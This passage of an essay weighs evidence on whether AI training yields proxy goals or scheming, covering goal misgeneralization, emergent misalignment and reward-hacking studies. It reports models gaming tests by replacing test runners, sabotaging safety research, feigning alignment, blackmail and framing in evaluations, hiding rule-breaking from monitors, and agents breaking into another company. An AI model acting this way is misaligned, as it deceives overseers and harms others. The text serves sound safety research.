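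Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a definite inner goal to count. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about frogs, which snap at flies. In a pond where almost every small black dot is a fly, a frog gets the same food whether it aims at flies or at dots, so selection doesn't favour either aim. They think there is no exact answer to which one the frog is aiming at, and that a process only has to produce good behaviour in the situations its product is likely to meet.

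That is enough for a frog that stays in its pond. In a laboratory, where the dots may be pellets, what sets off the snapping matters a good deal, whether or not we call it a goal. It also matters whether the agent is heading for doors or for red things. The worry about powerful AI concerns situations that training didn't include, so describing goals as patterns of behaviour doesn't remove it.

The example of addition defeats the strict counting argument, because it shows that training need not find the most common kind of solution. The hazy version survives better. In a reply to the essay, Carlsmith returned to Bob, who played golf last week in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses. Anyone who guessed from those numbers that Bob went to the cinema was wrong, but that tells us little about where he eats. The success of networks on new data would count against scheming if it showed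 that training prefers a kind of network that excludes schemers. Training may prefer networks that do the same thing on new data as on old, for example, but in one sense a schemer does too, since it pursues the same goal throughout and changes its behaviour only when it sees a chance to win.

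## What trained AI systems have shown so far

Counting possible goals and comparing AI with evolution are ways of guessing what training will produce, but people can now also look at what it has produced. According to *The evolution argument sucks*, this makes the comparison with evolution unnecessary. The essay uses war casualties as an analogy. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, so that is a reasonable forecast for a future war about which we know nothing else. For the war between Russia and Ukraine, however, even poor evidence about that war is a better guide than a rule about wars in general. The essay accepts that evolution may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, when there was little other evidence.

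Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a similar objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They argue that millions of people use AI systems every day, often with new tools and in situations that training never covered, yet users rarely if ever catch a system plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares list some alarming behaviour in the book's online appendix: Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and looks human rather than alien. A commenter replied, correctly, that an AI's preferences don't have to be alien to be dangerous.

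Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence". They argue that a chatbot's friendly answers reveal little about its goals because its developers repeatedly trained it to give them. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same argument would apply to a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. She might be a poisoner, but nobody should suspect her without specific evidence. But the coworker is a poor match for a chatbot, because we know how people generally behave when they could poison someone, and her employer didn't pick her from thousands of candidates for seeming friendly.

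Another commenter argued that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI systems are much more capable, so its absence now isn't reassuring. This is a fair reply, since people couldn't use contraception until someone invented it. But by the same reasoning, a chatbot that praises Hitler is also poor evidence about a future superintelligence. Existing systems are better evidence about narrower questions, such as whether models learn goals that were merely correlated with the reward.

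### Four predictions, and a way to do without comparisons

The comparisons suggest four things about trained models:

1. They will pursue proxies, as people pursue sugar and status.
2. Training will change behaviour that nobody rewarded, as breeding for milk made cows less fertile.
3. Their values will match the situations in which they earned reward, as a child's tastes match her upbringing.
4. Their behaviour will get worse when they have more options, as people had fewer children once they had contraception.

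Results from simulated markets and simulated evolution mostly qualify the first prediction. The systems they produce can score well without doing what people hoped the score would measure. For example, some models invented facts to win simulated customers.

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, a way to make predictions about AI training without analogies to animals or firms. Training strengthens whatever patterns of thought lead to actions that score well. A forecaster can therefore ask which patterns would contribute most to their own strengthening, and expect those patterns to influence the finished system.

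Suppose two patterns each drive half of a coding model's attempts. Programs from the first pattern pass the tests 90% of the time, and programs from the second pass 60% of the time. If training strengthens each pattern in proportion to its reward, the first pattern's share rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, after one round and to about 98% after ten. But if programs from both patterns pass 90% of the time, the shares stay equal, even if the patterns are directed at completely different goals.

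*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of pattern that could all get the highest possible score in training. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or influence after training, for its own sake. Carlsmith's schemers want that influence as a means to something else. A kludge is a collection of habits that happened to score well in training, such as flattering users or copying the expected answers into a program. All three would cheat on a test whenever cheating raised their score, so no one can tell them apart by their training scores.

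Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges would behave differently after training. If the model gained access to the computer that stores its scores, a fitness-seeker might alter them. A schemer might disable the software that monitors it. A kludge would probably keep flattering people and copying answers, because it has no aim that would lead it to a completely new strategy.

The behavioural selection model therefore supports the first prediction independently of the evidence from squirrels. The model doesn't settle which of the three patterns to expect. It also leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own goals, or when AI systems influence each other as people do through culture. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that reflection might matter most.

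### Agents that ran past the coin

The first clear demonstrations came from video games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents mostly ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging the monsters competently.

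A later experiment described in *CoinRun* (2023) shows why the success rate can be misleading. An agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in an agent's path. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. A similar change worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. They still tended to go there after training in which the cheese could be anywhere within a small region near the corner. They reliably looked for the cheese only when the region was quite large. So agents can keep following a proxy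 even after training that includes some cases where it fails, particularly if following it still usually earns the reward.

Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to people and expect proxies to be common for much the same reasons as Yudkowsky does. They also cite earlier work in which agents with little experience earned more of the true reward when they pursued a proxy, so pursuing one is not always a mistake during training.

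*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that nobody designed to demonstrate the problem. Other researchers had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow the expert. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and lost reward at each wrong sphere, although it could observe these losses.

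In another game, agents collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step games, where they met monsters almost all the time, kept collecting shields in 200-step games after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step games did not. Language models can make similar mistakes without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave a model, Gopher, ten examples of sums in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before answering. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was.

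These results support the prediction about proxies. Most of them don't help us estimate how often training goes wrong, because the experimenters usually chose training levels in which two goals fitted the reward equally well, and then a test in which the two goals led to different behavior. The results also fit the comparison with childhood learning, because the agents learned to do what had earned reward in the situations they had met.

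### Bad habits that spread

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The breeding comparison doesn't indicate which side effects to expect. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a group of AI experts surveyed in advance also failed to predict the result. The paper's explanation is that a model can learn to limit bad behavior to the situations it trained on, but behaving badly everywhere is a more stable and efficient solution. To give an invented example, "be malicious" is one change to a character the model has already learned from its training text, while "be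 malicious about code and kind about everything else" requires two.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that misalignment from narrow training is more brittle than earlier work implied. Its experiments did produce the effect, but a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, and some of the measured changes may come from features of the datasets, such as answer length. These results give more reason to distrust small differences in misalignment scores than to deny the effect.

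A more realistic case appeared in November 2025, when Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, which means earning reward by a trick instead of doing the task. They told a model about such tricks, either in its instructions or in invented documents that it trained on. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that came from Anthropic's real training and could be passed using the tricks. The model learned to cheat, but it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people, and pretended to share its developers' aims, although nobody had rewarded it for these other behaviors.

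When MacDiarmid's team changed the training instructions to allow cheating, the model still cheated but largely didn't become misaligned in other ways. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting. People can be similar. Someone who bluffs at poker every week doesn't usually start lying to her friends, because the rules of poker permit bluffing.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending its program before the tests ran or by copying in the expected answers. They measured misalignment in ten ways, including whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague for breaking the law. The five training runs without the changed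 instructions ended with average scores between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Runs with instructions that permitted cheating scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

They also tried to teach the model beforehand that cheating was acceptable, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented it as a way to find faults in tests. This worked by every direct measure, and the model spoke well of cheating even when questioners argued with it. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models that had read no such documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher than the five runs without the documents. Chance alone would produce that split only once in 126 times, so it is unlikely to be luck. The model's stated views on cheating were a bad guide to how further training would change it, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's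 complaint about noisy evidence.

Other teams found much less spread. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models at the UK AI Security Institute for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. With hints about the tricks, all four learned to cheat, but the most misaligned averaged only 4.0% to 6.4% on a set of misalignment tests. With invented documents instead of hints, one run of a small model averaged 12.8%, mainly because it framed its colleague 65% of the time. A second run did so 39% of the time. Jose and Stastny note that this team saw no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

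In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found that reward hacking led to almost no broader misalignment. They trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of programming tasks and let them discover ways to cheat for themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored close to zero on most of the misalignment tests that MacDiarmid's team had used, and the one exception was a fault that Kimi had before training. Telling the models in their instructions that cheating was evil didn't make them misaligned either.

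When given a new kind of task, these models often tried the first trick they came up with and then stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had probably learned a set of tricks (a kludge, in the terms of the behavioural selection model) rather than a drive to get reward. They suspect that the invented documents in the other studies may have encouraged the spread by linking the tricks with a malicious character, but acknowledge that their own training may have been too weak.

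Side effects clearly happen, but they range from severe to almost none, even when the cheating seems to be of the same kind. A breeder who knew only that selection has side effects couldn't have predicted this range. A breeder also can't change how selection for milk affects a cow's fertility by explaining its purpose to the cow, but in at least two studies, changing the model's instructions had a large effect on the side effects.

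### Fish, Python and the limits of testing

If models learn values that match their training situations, those values might be active only in similar situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model showed no misalignment on ordinary questions. None of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. When a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned.

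Mixing insecure code with ordinary friendly conversations produced stronger effects. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers when told to format their answers as a piece of text in the programming language Python.

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without that instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. Training a model on 10,000 friendly examples after the insecure code didn't remove the problem. Inoculation prompting left a similar weakness, because a prompt that resembled the training prompt could bring back the bad behaviour even if it meant the opposite. The weakness was smaller when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how companies train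 their models.

This fits Pope and Turner's idea that people's values consist of inclinations that are active only in some situations. It also weakens the argument from millions of harmless conversations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a trigger, and the model misbehaves in a quarter of those. A developer who tests 1,000 typical conversations has about a 2.5% chance of seeing any misbehaviour. Yet if a service handles ten million conversations a day, the model would misbehave in about 250 of them.

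Developers can do a lot about failures they already know how to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did the research on ten failures, including flattery, deception, power seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small model and testing the results.

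Each method's score on a test was the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that it closed. If the model scored 0.6 before and 0.8 after, the method had closed half of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests, which made it hard to do well by exploiting one test. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would get zero, compared with 53% under an ordinary average.

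For each of the ten failures, the top method beat the original model on a further test that the agents hadn't seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up when another AI questioned the models over several turns. When the agents worked with only one test, the improvement didn't generalise. The coin agents likewise needed some variety before they learned to look for the coin.

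Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took about six hours of work on average to do so. But the researchers could spend at most eight hours on an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead is luck. Monitors caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, for example by hiding their use of forbidden test data from the program that reviewed their code.

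This is good evidence that developers can get the behaviour they select for, even in conversations somewhat unlike those used in training. Dairy breeders had similar success once they began to measure fertility. But the methods reduced the failures without eliminating them, and they started from a list of ten failures. Finding unlisted ones is harder. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces a benchmark on which current AI research agents could not find reward hacks well enough. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* also warns that training might improve a model's results on behavioural tests without changing its underlying drives.

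### Systems with more room to act

The fourth prediction can only be tested on systems with real power, and some systems in 2026 had more than earlier ones. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers.

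That looks like the behaviour of fitness-seekers, which would care about the score and use any available means to raise it. A kludge could also have produced it, if training had often rewarded agents for inspecting the programs that tested them. The scheming explanation has less support because METR's finding concerns the score and not a distant plan, although a good schemer would try to leave no evidence of such a plan. The incident shows how much harm an interest in scoring can do once agents can break into another company, but it doesn't show that the interest was new.

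In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its Claude Opus 5.5 as "low", but a company's rating of its own product isn't independent evidence, and a low risk can reflect good safeguards as well as good motives in the model. The shelved release is more informative, because OpenAI had a financial reason to go ahead. It shows that a very capable model can still overstep its limits, and that its developers can notice in time to hold it back.

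These events support a gradual version of the prediction. Smaller models had been cheating on tests for years, and more capable ones found bigger ways to cheat. These events aren't the sharp left turn that Soares predicts, but he expects that to come later.

### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction | Strongest support | Main weakness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models pursue proxies | Agents ran past the coin and followed a bot that cost them reward | Experimenters built most of the cases, and more varied training often helped | Favoured as something that happens; frequency unknown |
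| Training changes behaviour nobody rewarded | Insecure code and cheating both led to unrelated misconduct | Two large models learned to cheat and changed little otherwise | Favoured, but the size of the change is hard to predict |
| Values match the training situations | Misconduct returned with fishing trips and Python, and retraining reduced all ten listed failures | The tests measured behaviour, not motives | Favoured for behaviour; cannot tell for values |
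| Behaviour gets worse as options widen | Agents attacked Hugging Face during a test | No system has yet had the power to take over, and most use remains harmless | Favoured in a gradual form; cannot tell for a sudden collapse |

Several of these results don't help us choose between the comparisons. The coin agents fit human evolution, childhood learning and Tryon's rats equally well, because in all three a product can score well for an unintended reason. The attack on Hugging Face fits people's new uses of technology, but it also fits the digital organisms that exploited their tests and firms that find a profitable way round a rule.

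The results of inoculation prompting are more useful for telling the analogies apart. The reward and the cheating stayed the same but the side effects changed, apparently because the model learned something different about what its cheating meant. Childhood learning can work the same way, since a child learns different things from pushing someone over in a rugby match and in a playground fight. Natural selection acting on genomes has no equivalent. The fish recipe result also fits childhood learning best, although animals too can learn to behave differently in different places.

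The behavioural selection model predicted the cheating but not its spread to other behaviour. Praising Nazis earned no extra reward in training, so a model that only wrote insecure code would have scored just as well as one that became generally malicious. Predicting which one training will produce requires knowing which is easier for a network to learn, and the experts in the survey got that wrong.
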